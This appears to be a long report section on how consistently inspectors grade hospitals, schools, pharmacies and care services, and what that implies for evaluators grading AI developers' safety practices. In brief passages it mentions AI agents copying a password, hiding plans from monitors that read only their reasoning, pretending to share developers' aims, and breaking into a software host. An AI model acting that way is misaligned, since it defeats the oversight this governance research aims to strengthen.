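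If two teams agreed on 95 percent of 40 ratings, they would still differ on two. Boyd and colleagues therefore wanted an overall rating that would not change because of one or two doubtful judgements, and suggested that CQC's method at the time did not achieve this.

### Dutch inspectors with a detailed form

A more detailed form does not necessarily make evaluators agree. Boyd and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which Dutch nursing-home inspectors differed significantly on 14 of 25 criteria. Later research found that the inspectors interpreted the criteria very differently, even though their form was highly structured.

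Tuijn, van den Bergh and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental studies to improve the reliability and validity of regulatory judgments*, tested ways to improve inspectors' judgments. They randomly assigned 25 inspectors to use either the existing form or a revised one, and 24 took part. The revised form described good practice instead of failings, and inspectors had to complete its checklist before giving a grade. Each inspector read 16 written cases, half about pressure ulcers and half about staff professionalism, and graded them on a four-level scale from "no risk" to "very high risk". Later, 15 of the inspectors met to rank some cases by risk and explain their reasons, then graded 16 new but similar cases with the existing form.

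The researchers measured reliability as the share of the variation in grades that came from differences between the cases. The rest came from inspectors being generally strict or lenient, or from less predictable disagreement. For one inspector judging professionalism with the old form, these three amounts were 0.41, 0.08 and 0.39, so the reliability was

0.41 / (0.41 + 0.08 + 0.39) ≈ 0.47

| | Professionalism | Pressure ulcers |
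|---|---|---|
| Old form | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Revised form | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Old form, after the meeting | 0.59 | 0.54 |

The revised form hardly helped, perhaps because nobody had trained the inspectors to use it. The inspectors were less consistent about pressure ulcers than about professionalism, although they considered ulcers the more concrete subject. On the old form, any one of eight weaknesses in ulcer care could lead to a grade of "slight risk", so the same grade could mean at least eight different things.

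These figures are much lower than the English ones, but the Dutch inspectors weren't necessarily worse. The Dutch cases all came from the middle of the scale, either "slight risk" or "high risk", because the inspectorate mainly visited homes that already looked risky. The English vignettes covered a wider range, which raises any measure of this kind. If the Dutch cases on professionalism had varied twice as much and the inspectors had made the same errors, the reliability would have been 0.64 instead of 0.47. Similarly, distinguishing between three fairly good AI developers is harder than telling a good one from a terrible one.

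Averaging several inspectors' grades would also improve reliability. For professionalism, the researchers estimated that the average grade from three inspectors using the old form without talking to each other would have a reliability of about 0.72, rising to 0.81 with five inspectors. The average from three inspectors who had attended the meeting would be as reliable as the average from five who had not.

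The inspectors became more consistent after the meeting, but on average their grades moved further from the reference answers a group of experts had agreed on beforehand. On professionalism, they went from about a quarter of a level too lenient to 0.85 of a level too strict. They did get better at telling which cases were riskier. Inspectors can clearly become more consistent with each other without moving closer to the reference answers, though the new cases may account for part of the shift.

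The meeting also revealed habits that changing the wording would not remove. Some inspectors never awarded "no risk", and others avoided "very high risk" to build goodwill with a nursing home. An AI evaluator who hopes a developer will invite him back could avoid the lowest grade for the same reason.

Many disagreements between evaluators are small. *High and Intensive Care in Psychiatry* compared two independent audits of 37 Dutch psychiatric wards. Exact agreement was below 75 percent on each of 52 items, but only 12 items were below that level when scores one point apart counted as agreement. The looser count needs some caution because two people choosing grades at random on a four-point scale would be within a point of each other 62.5 percent of the time.

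### When evaluators gather their own evidence

The English and Dutch studies used fixed written evidence, so they tested only how inspectors interpret what they read. Evaluators on a site visit also decide whom to interview and which records to open, so two teams may gather different facts.

This alone could produce a lot of disagreement. In the earlier example of a department where three of 40 people knew about an ignored warning, a team that interviewed 15 at random had a 77 percent chance of including at least one of the three. If two teams each drew their own random 15, the chance that only one team interviewed someone who knew would be 36 percent. The teams might well then give different grades, even if they would always grade the same file identically.

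A study of pharmacies in Uganda partly tested whether inspectors agree when given the same evidence. Sekayombya, Nahamya and colleagues (2019), in *Inter-rater reliability and validity of good pharmacy practices measures*, sent four pairs of inspectors to eight public health centres. Each pair had one inspector from the central drug authority and one based in a district. A very experienced central inspector accompanied every pair, and his judgements served as the reference. He chose the patients, medicines and records for the others to examine, but everyone scored the 67 measures separately. The inspectors therefore had the same material but could notice different things in it.

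The pairs' median agreement was 71 percent. It was 73 percent for measures that the researchers classed as objective and 56 percent for those that needed personal judgement. These are raw percentages, so some of the agreement was due to chance.

The inspectors differed more in their decisions on whether to certify each pharmacy. The central inspectors matched the reference at all eight health centres. The district inspectors matched it at only three, certifying four pharmacies that should have failed and failing the only one that should have passed. Alpha for the district inspectors and the reference would be about −0.36, which means they agreed less often than chance would predict, though eight cases are too few for the exact figure to be reliable.

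A pharmacy had to pass every critical measure to be certified. In each of the four wrongly certified pharmacies, the district inspector differed from the reference on only one critical measure. This rule may be right for safety, but it means that one lenient judgement can change the result. Sekayombya and colleagues suspected that the district inspectors were more lenient because they knew how few resources the health centres had.

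The central inspectors' perfect record is less impressive than it sounds. The reference inspector failed seven of the eight pharmacies, so an inspector who automatically failed every pharmacy would have agreed with him on seven. He was also a central inspector himself, and his colleagues may have shared his habits as well as his knowledge. The researchers counted missing critical measures as passes, which may have made certification slightly more likely.

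### Two inspectors in the same school

Ofsted's *Do two inspectors inspecting the same school make consistent decisions?* (2017) comes closer to testing whole visits. It used one-day inspections of primary schools that Ofsted had previously rated good. An inspector could decide that the school was still good, that it might now be outstanding, or that there wasn't enough evidence that it was still good. Either of the last two decisions led to a full inspection.

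At each school, a lead inspector carried out the normal inspection while a second inspector conducted a separate one. Both attended the opening meeting with the headteacher, though only the lead was supposed to speak. After that, they were meant to work separately, and each emailed a decision to Ofsted's regional office before they could compare findings.

The inspectors agreed in 22 of 24 schools, or 92 percent. Ofsted calculated a weighted kappa of 0.795, which corrects for chance agreement and counts larger disagreements more heavily. Krippendorff's alpha for the same decisions, with all disagreements counted equally, is about 0.85.

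At one of the two schools where the inspectors disagreed, they had listened to the same leaders in the same room, and their disagreement was mainly about interpretation. The lead thought the school might be outstanding, while her colleague doubted that it was still good. At the other school, they disagreed mainly because they had different evidence. The lead spoke to the chair of governors and toured the school with the headteacher, while the second inspector had access only to another governor and a less senior member of staff. Full inspections later found that both schools were still good.

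The inspectors also recorded their provisional views during the day. In the 20 schools where both had written one down by mid-morning, they agreed in 15 at that point and in 18 by the end of the day. Ofsted attributes the increase to the variety of evidence they had gathered by then. At one school, for example, the second inspector began to worry about safeguarding after the chair of governors gave unconvincing answers. The lead was touring the school at the time but later became concerned after talking to pupils about bullying. Evaluators can find a problem in several ways if it is widespread enough, but they are less likely to agree about one that only three people know of.

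The result is encouraging but limited. Ofsted wanted about 80 schools and arranged 54 inspections, but headteachers opted out of eight and regional offices cancelled 17, often because they had no second inspector to send. With only 24 schools in the analysis, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 73 to 99 percent. Some pairs of inspectors also did not work independently. At one school, an observer saw the inspectors discuss their decision before making it.

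Some of the decisions were easy. One headteacher told both inspectors at the start that his school required improvement. All the inspectors were senior staff, and they started by assuming that a good school was still good, which gave them the same default answer. Schools Week's *Ofsted reform should focus on inspection reliability first* points out that Ofsted had not repeated the exercise and that nobody had tested the reliability of "inadequate" grades. Three of the 24 schools later received that grade, but the pairs of inspectors had decided only that those schools needed a full inspection.

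The studies differ in how much the inspectors had in common:

| Study | What the inspectors shared | What they did separately | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boyd and colleagues | All the evidence, in writing | Interpreted it | Alpha of 0.79 for individuals' ratings |
| Tuijn and colleagues | All the evidence, in writing | Interpreted it | Reliability of 0.35 to 0.47 with the old form |
| Sekayombya and colleagues | The premises, records and patients | Examined and interpreted them | Median of 71%, not corrected for chance |
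| Ofsted | The school, the day and the opening meeting | Gathered and interpreted most of the evidence | 92%; weighted kappa of 0.795 |

The studies used different measures and some had harder cases, so the last column can't be used to rank the inspectors. The Australian nursing-home study described earlier, in which a nurse and a government team visited at the same time, should be grouped with Ofsted's. Two teams that visited an AI developer three months apart would share even less evidence than Ofsted's pairs did, and the developer might have changed in the meantime.

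### How much agreement is enough

Before its study, Ofsted decided that 80 percent agreement or a kappa of 0.7 would probably count as high. It had found little research on inspection, so it based these figures partly on exam marking. In the studies it cites, coefficients for examiners marking long or complex answers ranged from 0.72 in English to 0.97 for parts of some exams with relatively complex mark schemes.

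How much agreement to aim for also depends on how the grade is used. If it determines whether a developer may release a model, a one-level disagreement could matter a great deal. If managers only use it to see where to improve, they can tolerate much more disagreement, especially if the report explains the reasons for the grade.

Evaluators could easily agree more often by asking simpler questions. In *The nuance of reliability studies* (2019), Ofsted acknowledged that a standard list of yes-or-no questions might make its inspections more consistent, but thought this a poor use of human intelligence. Two evaluators will nearly always agree on whether a developer has a whistleblowing policy and less often on whether staff trust it, but the second question is much more useful to answer.

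### Measuring agreement at AI developers

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index would be an obvious place to start measuring agreement, because several experts graded the same companies from the same evidence. The institute keeps each expert's marks confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate alpha, but it could publish an alpha for each domain without revealing those marks.

The nine companies' overall grades ranged from C+ to F, so the graders could achieve a high alpha by agreeing that Anthropic was better than Mistral, even if they disagreed on whether it was better than OpenAI. The institute could also report how often its graders put the top three companies in the same order. Because its staff had gathered the evidence beforehand, alpha would measure only how consistently the graders interpreted it, as with the English hospital vignettes.

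The cheapest test would be to have a second team grade the developer from the complete evidence file without seeing the first team's grades. This would reveal differences in interpretation, but not evidence the first team had failed to look for. A second evaluator could test for that too by joining the visit, choosing interviews and records independently, and submitting grades before talking to the others, much as Ofsted's second inspectors did. The developer would have to answer some questions twice. Unlike the headteachers, it should not be able to opt out, because the companies whose grades were most open to dispute might be the ones that refused.

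## Making grades consistent across AI developers

An organisation whose evaluators disagree can train them together, define its grades in more detail, or check the grades before publishing them. Inspectorates and accreditors in health care and education have tried all three, but researchers have measured the benefits of only some, mostly in small studies.

### Practising on the same cases

In a calibration session, every evaluator reads the same file and writes down a grade with reasons. They then reveal their grades, argue about the differences and try again with a new file. The most useful files fall near the boundary between two grades, since evaluators need little practice at recognising serious failures.

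*Insightful Practice* (Murphy, Aitchison and colleagues, 2015) studied how consistently senior staff at the medical school in Dundee judged students' responses to feedback. Each of 28 students compiled a portfolio of feedback and plans for improvement. Three assessors attended a group training session with a calibration exercise and then marked 14 of the portfolios. Another three had only one-to-one training and marked the other 14. The table gives the reliability of each group's overall ratings, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

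| Number of assessors averaged | Calibrated | Uncalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.40 |

The researchers wanted a reliability of at least 0.8 for decisions with serious consequences, which two calibrated assessors achieved. If one assessor has a reliability of *r*, the average of *k* assessors has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With *r* at 0.18, it would take 19 uncalibrated assessors to reach 0.8.

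One uncalibrated assessor gave an average rating of 3.64 out of 7 and another gave 5.36, while the calibrated assessors' averages ranged only from 4.07 to 4.64. A less careful check would have missed this difference, because both groups had the same overall average, 4.43, and in both groups each assessor's marks for a student's engagement, insight and planned action were closely correlated.

Calibration may help less than this comparison suggests. Murphy and colleagues did not assign assessors at random. The second group missed the calibration because of other commitments. The two groups also marked different students, and if the second group's students were more alike, they would have been harder to tell apart. With only 14 portfolios, the confidence interval for two calibrated assessors runs from 0.57 to 0.95.

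Calibration sessions can also lead evaluators to agree on the wrong grade. The Dutch nursing-home inspectors became more consistent after a meeting but moved further from the experts' answers. Each session therefore needs a well-argued reference grade for every case, and preferably cases where later events showed whether the warning signs mattered. Writing such cases probably takes more work than the day or two that each evaluator spends on them.

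### Describing each grade

On the four-point scale for monitoring described earlier, a developer can get a 3 or a 4 only if its staff respond "in time". Evaluators will interpret this more consistently if the guide includes examples. In an example of a response that was in time, an agent copies a password at 2:10 a.m. and an engineer stops it at 2:50, before it has used the password. In an example of one that was too late, the engineer opens the alert just as quickly but has to wait until 9 a.m. for permission to stop the agent. If the guide included only the first example, evaluators might start to treat 40 minutes as the limit.

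Vague wording seems to cause disagreement. *The Forensic High and Intensive Care Monitor* reports on 15 audits of forensic psychiatric care, in which auditors reached the researchers' target of 75 percent agreement on 42 of 69 items. The reason the researchers found most often for low agreement on the other items was unclear or unspecific wording. Auditors agreed exactly on the scores for nurses and social workers in 87 percent of the audits, but on the score for "stepped care" in only 40 percent.

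Rewriting a standard can help make grades more consistent. *Testing and Iterative Improvement of the CEN ISO/TS 82304-2* describes how several organisations assessed health apps against one quality standard in three rounds, with revisions along the way. The study used Gwet's AC1, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance.

| Round | Median agreement | Questions with good agreement, out of 69 | Questions with poor agreement, out of 69 |
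|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 24 | 22 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 43 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 41 | 4 |

Most of the improvement came between the first two rounds. Some of it may have come from the assessors getting used to the standard. An organisation that grades AI developers should still expect its first set of descriptions to have serious faults, and should test them on a few files before any developer's reputation depends on them.

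### Grading alone, then together

If evaluators discuss a case before they grade it, whoever speaks first may sway the rest. They can prevent this by each submitting a written grade before the discussion. This adds very little work if two people have already examined the evidence, but a good deal if a second person has to examine it just to provide a grade.

*Monitoring Quality Across Home Visiting Models* (Heany, Torres and colleagues, 2018) tested independent grading at eight Michigan agencies that send staff to visit families at home. For each agency, two trained reviewers read documents in advance and spent a day on site looking at client files and interviewing staff. Each reviewer then separately rated 72 measures as fully met, partially met or unmet.

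Every measure had its own written criteria. For example, an agency's policy on the content of home visits had to cover three points, and the measure was only partially met if fewer than three were clear, complete and in line with the programme's requirements. Yet Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.24 to 0.45 between reviewers, depending on the type of programme. Assuming they would have agreed on 60 percent of the measures by chance, they disagreed on about 16 to 22 of the 72 measures. The researchers had chosen agencies with a record of success, which may have lowered kappa by leaving few clear failures for the reviewers to agree on.

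The two reviewers then compared notes and settled every disagreement, and the agency received one agreed report. The report did not show how often they had differed. An organisation that keeps only agreed grades cannot tell from them which standards its evaluators interpret differently.

Discussion can improve a grade, because one evaluator may have overlooked a document or misread a criterion. *How hospital survey teams function* cites research suggesting that inspectors are more reliable when they can share their thoughts, but adds that very few studies have examined how inspectors work together. In Michigan, the findings matched those of the programmes' own reviews on 87 percent of standards, but this was a loose comparison of whether both had found strengths or gaps. It didn't test whether the discussions had made the ratings more accurate.

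Discussion can also produce agreement without accuracy. Imagine three evaluators who have to decide whether a safeguard is adequate, each with an independent 70 percent chance of being right. The chance that the majority is right is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

Suppose three assessors choose independently between two grades, and each is right 70 percent of the time. All three will agree only 37 percent of the time, but the grade chosen by the majority will be right about 78 percent of the time. If the two junior members always defer to the team leader, the team will seem more reliable because all three always agree, but its grade will be right only 70 percent of the time.

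Written grades make this kind of deference easier to see. If junior evaluators nearly always switch to the leader's grade and the leader never switches to theirs, someone should ask why. It also helps if the leader speaks last.

Shared assumptions are harder to detect. If all three evaluators believe that an agent can't hide a plan when it writes out its reasoning, each will independently give a good grade to a monitor that reads only that reasoning, and they will have no disagreement to discuss. An evaluator from another field, such as someone who breaks into computer systems for a living, might ask how they know this. In the English hospital study, the mix of professions hardly affected how consistent a group was, but an evaluator who catches an error the others share is valuable even if agreement falls.

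### Comparing one visit with another

Even when a team's members agree on a grade for good reasons, they may be stricter than the team visiting another developer. Moderators can catch this by comparing each team's proposed grades and evidence with those from other visits, and can send back any grades they can't reconcile.

Volunteers visit American medical schools and recommend whether each one should be found compliant with the standards, and the Liaison Committee on Medical Education makes the decision. In *Consistency in decision-making between survey teams and the decision-making body*, Robert Hash, the committee's assistant secretary, describes volunteer teams as cheap but a possible source of inconsistency. He credits training, the choice of team members and a multi-stage review of each report with making decisions more consistent. However, he is assessing his own organisation, and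 the visitors and committee could also agree because the visitors have learned which recommendations the committee will accept.

Moderators can notice that one team gave a 3 for evidence that earned a 2 elsewhere, but they can't notice that a team failed to interview the night shift. To find out how much a grade depends on what the team looks for, the organisation has to send a second team to the same developer.

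*A prospective, multi-method, multi-disciplinary, multi-level, collaborative, social-organisational design* sets out a plan for such a test but reports no results. Two matched teams would survey the same health service together but interview staff and hold their discussions separately. Neither the teams nor the health service would know which team's verdict counted, because a team that knew it was there only for research might work less hard, and managers might save their best witnesses for the team whose verdict counted.

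Having a second team repeat the evaluation takes the most work of these methods. METR's study of Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks, and repeating it would have taken about 28 more. Evaluators could reasonably do this for a random sample of visits.

Keeping a record of past decisions is a much cheaper way to try to make grades consistent. Each entry includes the facts, the grade and the reason for it. For example, a developer might have received a 2 for monitoring because alerts went unanswered all weekend, even though managers knew about the problem and had begun to hire weekend staff. A later team that finds similar facts has to give the same grade or explain why its grade differs. It is hard to say how much this would improve agreement, because the studies of inspectors tested training, wording and discussion, but not records of past decisions.

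Precedents also go out of date. A weekend's delay might be tolerable when agents work under supervision for an hour at a time, but reckless a year later when they run for days by themselves. Evaluators should record the conditions that made a decision reasonable and stop relying on it when those conditions change, because otherwise one lenient decision could lead to lenient grades for every later developer.

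### What makes AI developers harder to compare

If evaluators graded five areas at each of five developers, they would have only 25 pairs of independent grades a year with which to measure agreement. If 20 of those pairs matched, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be between 59 and 93 percent. If the same share matched over three years, the range would narrow to about 69 to 88 percent, but by then the evaluators and the standards might have changed.

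AI developers change quickly, which makes it hard to compare grades from year to year. If a developer's monitoring grade drops from 3 to 2 in a year, either the monitoring got worse or the evaluators got stricter. To find out which, this year's evaluators could grade last year's file without seeing its original grade. If they also give it a 2, the evaluators have probably become stricter. Regrading a few old files every year would give the whole scale a fixed reference point.

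**Assessors have different tasks and see different evidence.** Anthropic is developing three levels of access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. At the first level, evaluators investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. SecureBio is at this level and is reviewing one chapter of a risk report. At the second level, evaluators see more and can publish without approval, apart from redactions. METR is at the third level, where evaluators have access like an employee's. OpenAI's four assessors also each have a different task.

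METR might read Anthropic's internal messages and give it a 2 for acting on staff warnings, while another assessor speaks only to approved employees at OpenAI and gives it a 3. Readers could not tell which company handled warnings better, because the second assessor might have found the same problems if given the same access. Calibrating how the assessors interpret evidence wouldn't help, because they would still have seen different amounts of it.

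**Few people are qualified to do these evaluations.** Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls for expertise that includes how evaluations can go wrong, such as when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Until there are more evaluators, the same few organisations will probably write the standards, train newcomers and carry out the visits. Their grades may be consistent partly because the organisations share blind spots.

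Secrecy may be the largest obstacle to consistent grades. INPO's permanent evaluators go from one nuclear plant to another, so they know what a good maintenance department looks like. AI developers fear that an evaluator who moved between companies this way would carry their methods to a rival. In October 2026, Reuters reported that one measure under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

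Such a rule would remove one of the main ways to make grades consistent. An evaluator who has seen only one company can't know whether its two-hour response to alerts is unusually fast or slow. He could move to another company later, but by the time he could compare the two, his knowledge of the first would be out of date, and he might not be free to discuss it.

The effect depends on whether the rule applies to individuals or to whole organisations. By late November, METR had arrangements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so one organisation could work at two developers. But Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR's team at Anthropic works in isolation, and that even METR researchers on other projects with Anthropic can't see its work. METR may therefore have people who know each company well but nobody who is free to compare the two in detail.

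The developers' fear is reasonable. Clubic also reports that Anthropic withholds the design of its models from METR's team because evaluators may work for other companies. If evaluators agreed to work for only one company at a time, that company might show them more, and each grade would be based on better evidence. But nobody could then say whether a 3 at one developer meant the same as a 3 at another.

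### A design that might work

The following design is a proposal based on this evidence, most of which comes from hospitals, schools and similar services. Nobody appears to have tried it at AI developers.

Evaluators would begin with a small core of perhaps five standards that apply to every developer, such as adequate monitoring of agents and a proper response to staff warnings. Each standard would specify the minimum evidence needed for a grade. A team that couldn't get that evidence would report the standard as "not graded". Evaluators could still investigate anything else, but wouldn't give it a comparable grade.

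The core has to contain its own expectations instead of relying on those in each developer's safety framework. In Michigan, the review scheme relied on the programmes' own rules for matters such as caseloads, and one programme had no such rules. Reviewers rated the reliability of that programme's reviews at 3.1 out of 6, compared with about 5.1 for two other programmes. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify developers' safety claims, and expresses the hope that other evaluators will adopt the approach. If developers agreed on the wording of a few such claims, evaluators could use them as evidence for the core standards.

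Before the first visit, all evaluators would grade a set of anonymised cases built from past findings. Developers should get the cases too. In *Stakeholder perspectives on implementing accreditation programs*, one participant warned that a programme can't work if the organisation and the surveyor understand a standard differently. OpenAI has said, in a statement quoted by Boise State Public Radio, that it wants to share what it learns from its assessors to help establish good practice, so evaluators could reasonably ask it to contribute cases.

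During a visit, **two evaluators would grade each area independently**, each choosing some of the interviews and records. They would then try to agree on a grade. The organisation would keep both independent grades and any agreed grade. If the evaluators still disagreed, the report would give both views.

A moderation panel would compare the results across developers. Its members would have clearance to see evidence from several developers but would never work as embedded evaluators. They would read the files at each developer's premises, take no copies, and see only the evidence behind the core grades. For example, they would not need to know how a developer trains its models to compare how long alerts wait. The panel could change a grade only with written reasons, which would go into the record of precedents.

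Finally, the organisation would **publish figures on how closely its graders agreed**. For each area, it would report how often the two independent grades matched, how often they were within one step, and Krippendorff's alpha across all developers. It would also report how often discussion and moderation had changed a grade, and in which direction, because readers would want to know why if moderators had raised ten grades and lowered none.

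Making grades consistent would take considerable work. If five developers each receive a team of six for four weeks a year, the visits take 120 person-weeks. The table gives estimates of the extra work, based on assumed figures.

| Extra work | Assumption | Person-weeks a year |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 30 evaluators, two days each | 12 |
| Second independent grade | Two weeks for each of 25 area grades | 50 |
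| Moderation | Five people, one week per developer | 25 |
| Second full team | One visit in five | 24 |
| Total | | 111 |

Grading every area twice to make the grades consistent would nearly double the work. Evaluators could reduce the work by grading only a random selection of areas twice. They should not limit second grades to areas that look doubtful, because that would miss mistakes made by confident evaluators.

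The panel is the weakest part of the design. It would put evidence from rival companies in front of the same people, which the developers are trying to avoid. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that information relevant to risk can overlap with the secrets developers most want to keep. If the developers refused, each visiting team could write anonymised summaries for the panel instead. The panel would then depend on each team to notice which facts mattered, so it might miss the differences it was meant to find.

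Anonymity is also doubtful in such a small industry. Anyone who follows AI would recognise a case in which agents broke into a company that hosts open-source software, and would know how it ended. Authors can change details or combine incidents, but a case altered too much may no longer resemble anything that happens at a real developer.

METR's pilot with four developers is probably the best foundation for a trial. METR assessed whole companies and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, independently of model releases. A second round could add two independent grades for a single area, such as monitoring, at little extra cost. But the graders would be METR staff, who have trained and worked together. If their grades agreed, another organisation would have to grade the same evidence to show whether the agreement came from the standards or from METR's habits.

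## Whether grades track safety

Two organisations could give a developer the same grade for monitoring and both be wrong, so agreement between them does not show that the grade is valid. To test validity, researchers compare grades with something the evaluators did not produce. They can check whether sites with better grades later have better outcomes, or whether grades match an independent measure taken at about the same time. They also study whether sites improve after a visit, but that is evidence about the visit more than the grade, since a grade can be accurate even if the site does not improve.

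Inconsistent grading makes a valid grade look worse than it is. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship, the correlation that researchers observe is roughly

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the grades × reliability of the outcome measure)

Suppose the quality that inspectors are trying to grade has a correlation of 0.6 with patients' outcomes. If the grades have a reliability of 0.47, as a single Dutch inspector's did for staff professionalism, and the outcome measure has a reliability of 0.5, researchers will see a correlation of only about 0.29. More consistent grading would raise the observed correlation, unless the true correlation is zero.

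### Ratings of maternity units

CQC's inspectors interview staff and patients, watch care and read records, much as evaluators of an AI developer would. *A Comparison of Regulatory Maternity Unit Ratings With Clinical Outcomes* (Henderson, Gurol‐Urganci and colleagues, 2025) compared CQC's ratings with outcomes for 501,719 women who gave birth in England between April 2018 and March 2019. Eleven of the 156 maternity units were "outstanding", 110 were "good", and 35 were in the two lowest categories, which the researchers combined because few units were "inadequate".

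| Outcome | Outstanding | Good | Requires improvement or inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe complications for the mother | 1.2% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Severe complications for the baby | 4.3% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| Stillbirth or death within 28 days | 0.14% | 0.14% | 0.16% |
| Caesarean during labour | 16.8% | 16.6% | 15.8% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between the women and between the units, none of these outcomes varied significantly with the rating. Outcomes varied considerably from unit to unit, so inspectors had differences to find, but most of the variation was between units with the same rating. CQC's separate safety rating tracked outcomes no better than the overall rating did. Old ratings don't seem to explain the result, because the researchers found much the same when they used the ratings closest in time to the births.

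The study included only 11 outstanding units, so it cannot rule out a modest relationship between grades and safety. The true rate of severe complications for mothers could plausibly be anywhere from 0.87 to 1.5 percent in those units and from 0.87 to 1.1 percent in the lowest-graded group. Outstanding units might therefore be about a fifth safer for mothers than the lowest-graded units, or considerably more dangerous.

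A poor rating may also have prompted some units to improve. Two-thirds of the units had an inspection during the study period or in the year before. If a unit fixed its problems after a bad rating, its later patients would do well and the rating would look mistaken, even though it had been accurate and useful. This problem affects any comparison of grades with later outcomes, and it gets worse the more seriously people take the grades.

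Henderson and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the ratings are not a reliable way to identify underperforming maternity units. They suggest that the ratings may partly reflect the patients a unit serves, since women from the most deprived neighbourhoods were more likely to give birth in a low-rated unit. The difference was small, though, with these women making up 29 percent of patients in the lowest-rated group and 27 percent in outstanding units.

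Other evidence suggests that CQC's ratings do measure something. *Wisdom of patients* found that the better patients' feedback about a hospital was in the 90 days before an inspection, the higher its rating was likely to be. However, Allen, Walshe and colleagues (*Do performance indicators predict regulator ratings of healthcare providers?*, 2019) tried to predict hospitals' ratings from a large set of performance indicators that CQC itself had selected. According to Henderson and colleagues, the indicators did not predict the ratings.

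Patients and inspectors can see whether nurses are attentive, but they can't easily detect a slightly raised risk of a rare complication. Henderson and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors concentrate on culture and people's experiences, and that regulators use comprehensive data to judge clinical outcomes. AI evaluators might find the same division of labour useful, because after two weeks of interviews they may have a good idea of whether staff trust their managers but still be unable to estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe well.

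### Good hospitals, or hospitals that inspectors improved

Even when highly graded hospitals have better outcomes, the visits may not be the reason. Hospitals that were already well run may simply get good grades, which researchers call *selection*, or the visits may make hospitals better, which is an *effect*. A patient choosing a hospital can use a grade that reflects only selection, but a government deciding whether to pay for visits needs to know whether they have an effect.

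An American study by Lam and colleagues, published in *The BMJ* in 2018, compared 3,337 hospitals accredited by independent bodies with 1,063 reviewed by state agencies. It covered more than four million patients aged 65 or over. Among those with any of 15 common medical conditions, 10.2 percent died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6 percent at state-reviewed hospitals, but the difference did not meet the study's preset threshold for statistical significance. For six kinds of surgery, mortality was 2.4 percent in both groups. Accredited hospitals readmitted slightly fewer medical patients, but patients rated state-reviewed hospitals slightly higher.

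Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, objected that researchers should measure the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve. The objection is partly fair, but most patients would expect an accredited hospital to be better at keeping them alive. Another limitation is that Lam and colleagues were comparing two kinds of inspection, since state agencies inspect hospitals too. Their result does not show what would happen to a hospital that nobody inspected.

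The wider research on accreditation looks more favourable. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a review of published studies, found 24 that examined patients' outcomes. Fifteen reported a positive effect, five reported no effect, and none reported an overall negative effect. But many of these studies could not show whether accreditation improved hospitals or better hospitals were more likely to get accredited. *Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals*, for example, found that heart-attack patients in South Korea were somewhat less likely to die within 30 days at accredited hospitals, but those hospitals may have been better before they were accredited.

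Comparing hospitals with their own past removes the effect of lasting differences between them. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* did this for South Korean hospitals newly accredited in 2014 and found that fewer heart-attack and stroke patients died after accreditation than before, but treatment may have been improving everywhere at the time. A Mexican study, *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare*, also used a control group. It found no significant improvement overall, and possibly a rise in hospital deaths. The researchers wondered whether accredited hospitals had begun to receive sicker patients.

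*The effect of external inspections on safety in acute hospitals* (Castro-Avila, Bloor and Thompson, 2019) examines pressure ulcers and falls that injure patients before and after CQC inspections in England, using data from 2012 to 2016. Good nursing can often prevent both kinds of harm. In one year, CQC inspected 66 hospital trusts under its new method and 46 under its old one. Both harms were already becoming less common before CQC announced the inspections, in the trusts it inspected and in the control group. They declined more slowly after an inspection, according to the University of York's *Questions over external NHS inspections*.

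Both kinds of harm fell between the first and last months of the study, so a researcher who compared only those two months might have credited the inspectors. The slower improvement does not prove that inspections do damage, because trusts may have made the easiest improvements first. But preparing for inspectors takes staff away from other work. By one estimate, the opportunity cost to a trust of a single CQC inspection is between about £170,000 and £418,000.

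Inspections may help the worst performers more. The conference abstract *Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspections reduce adverse events on acute hospitals with poor performance* makes this claim based on a separate analysis of the 47 trusts that had not been improving. But some of those trusts had probably just had bad luck and would have improved without an inspection. Evaluators who return to an AI developer after a terrible year should likewise expect some of its improvement to come from its luck returning to normal.

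### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

On 7 March 2002, during a refuelling shutdown, the owner of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a cavity in the steel lid of its reactor vessel. Reactor water, which contains boric acid, had leaked through a cracked nozzle and, over several years, corroded a hole about four by five inches through six inches of steel. According to the NRC, only the stainless steel lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick, remained at that spot. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, called it the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

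The NRC used to grade nuclear plants in four areas as superior, good or acceptable. In 1997 it graded Davis-Besse superior in maintenance, engineering and plant support, and good in operations. The NRC's regional administrator told the owner that the plant's nuclear work was "excellent overall".

INPO's grade for Davis-Besse does not appear to be public, but a confidential report that INPO issued on the plant after the discovery leaked to the press in November 2002 (Ideastream Public Media, 2002). Outsiders also cannot check whether plants that INPO graded 1 went on to have fewer problems than plants it graded 3. In 1993 the campaign group Public Citizen compared NRC and INPO assessments of 56 nuclear facilities and reported many disparities, according to an NRC review of the Davis-Besse comparison. These might mean that one evaluator was wrong, or only that the two were looking for different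 things.

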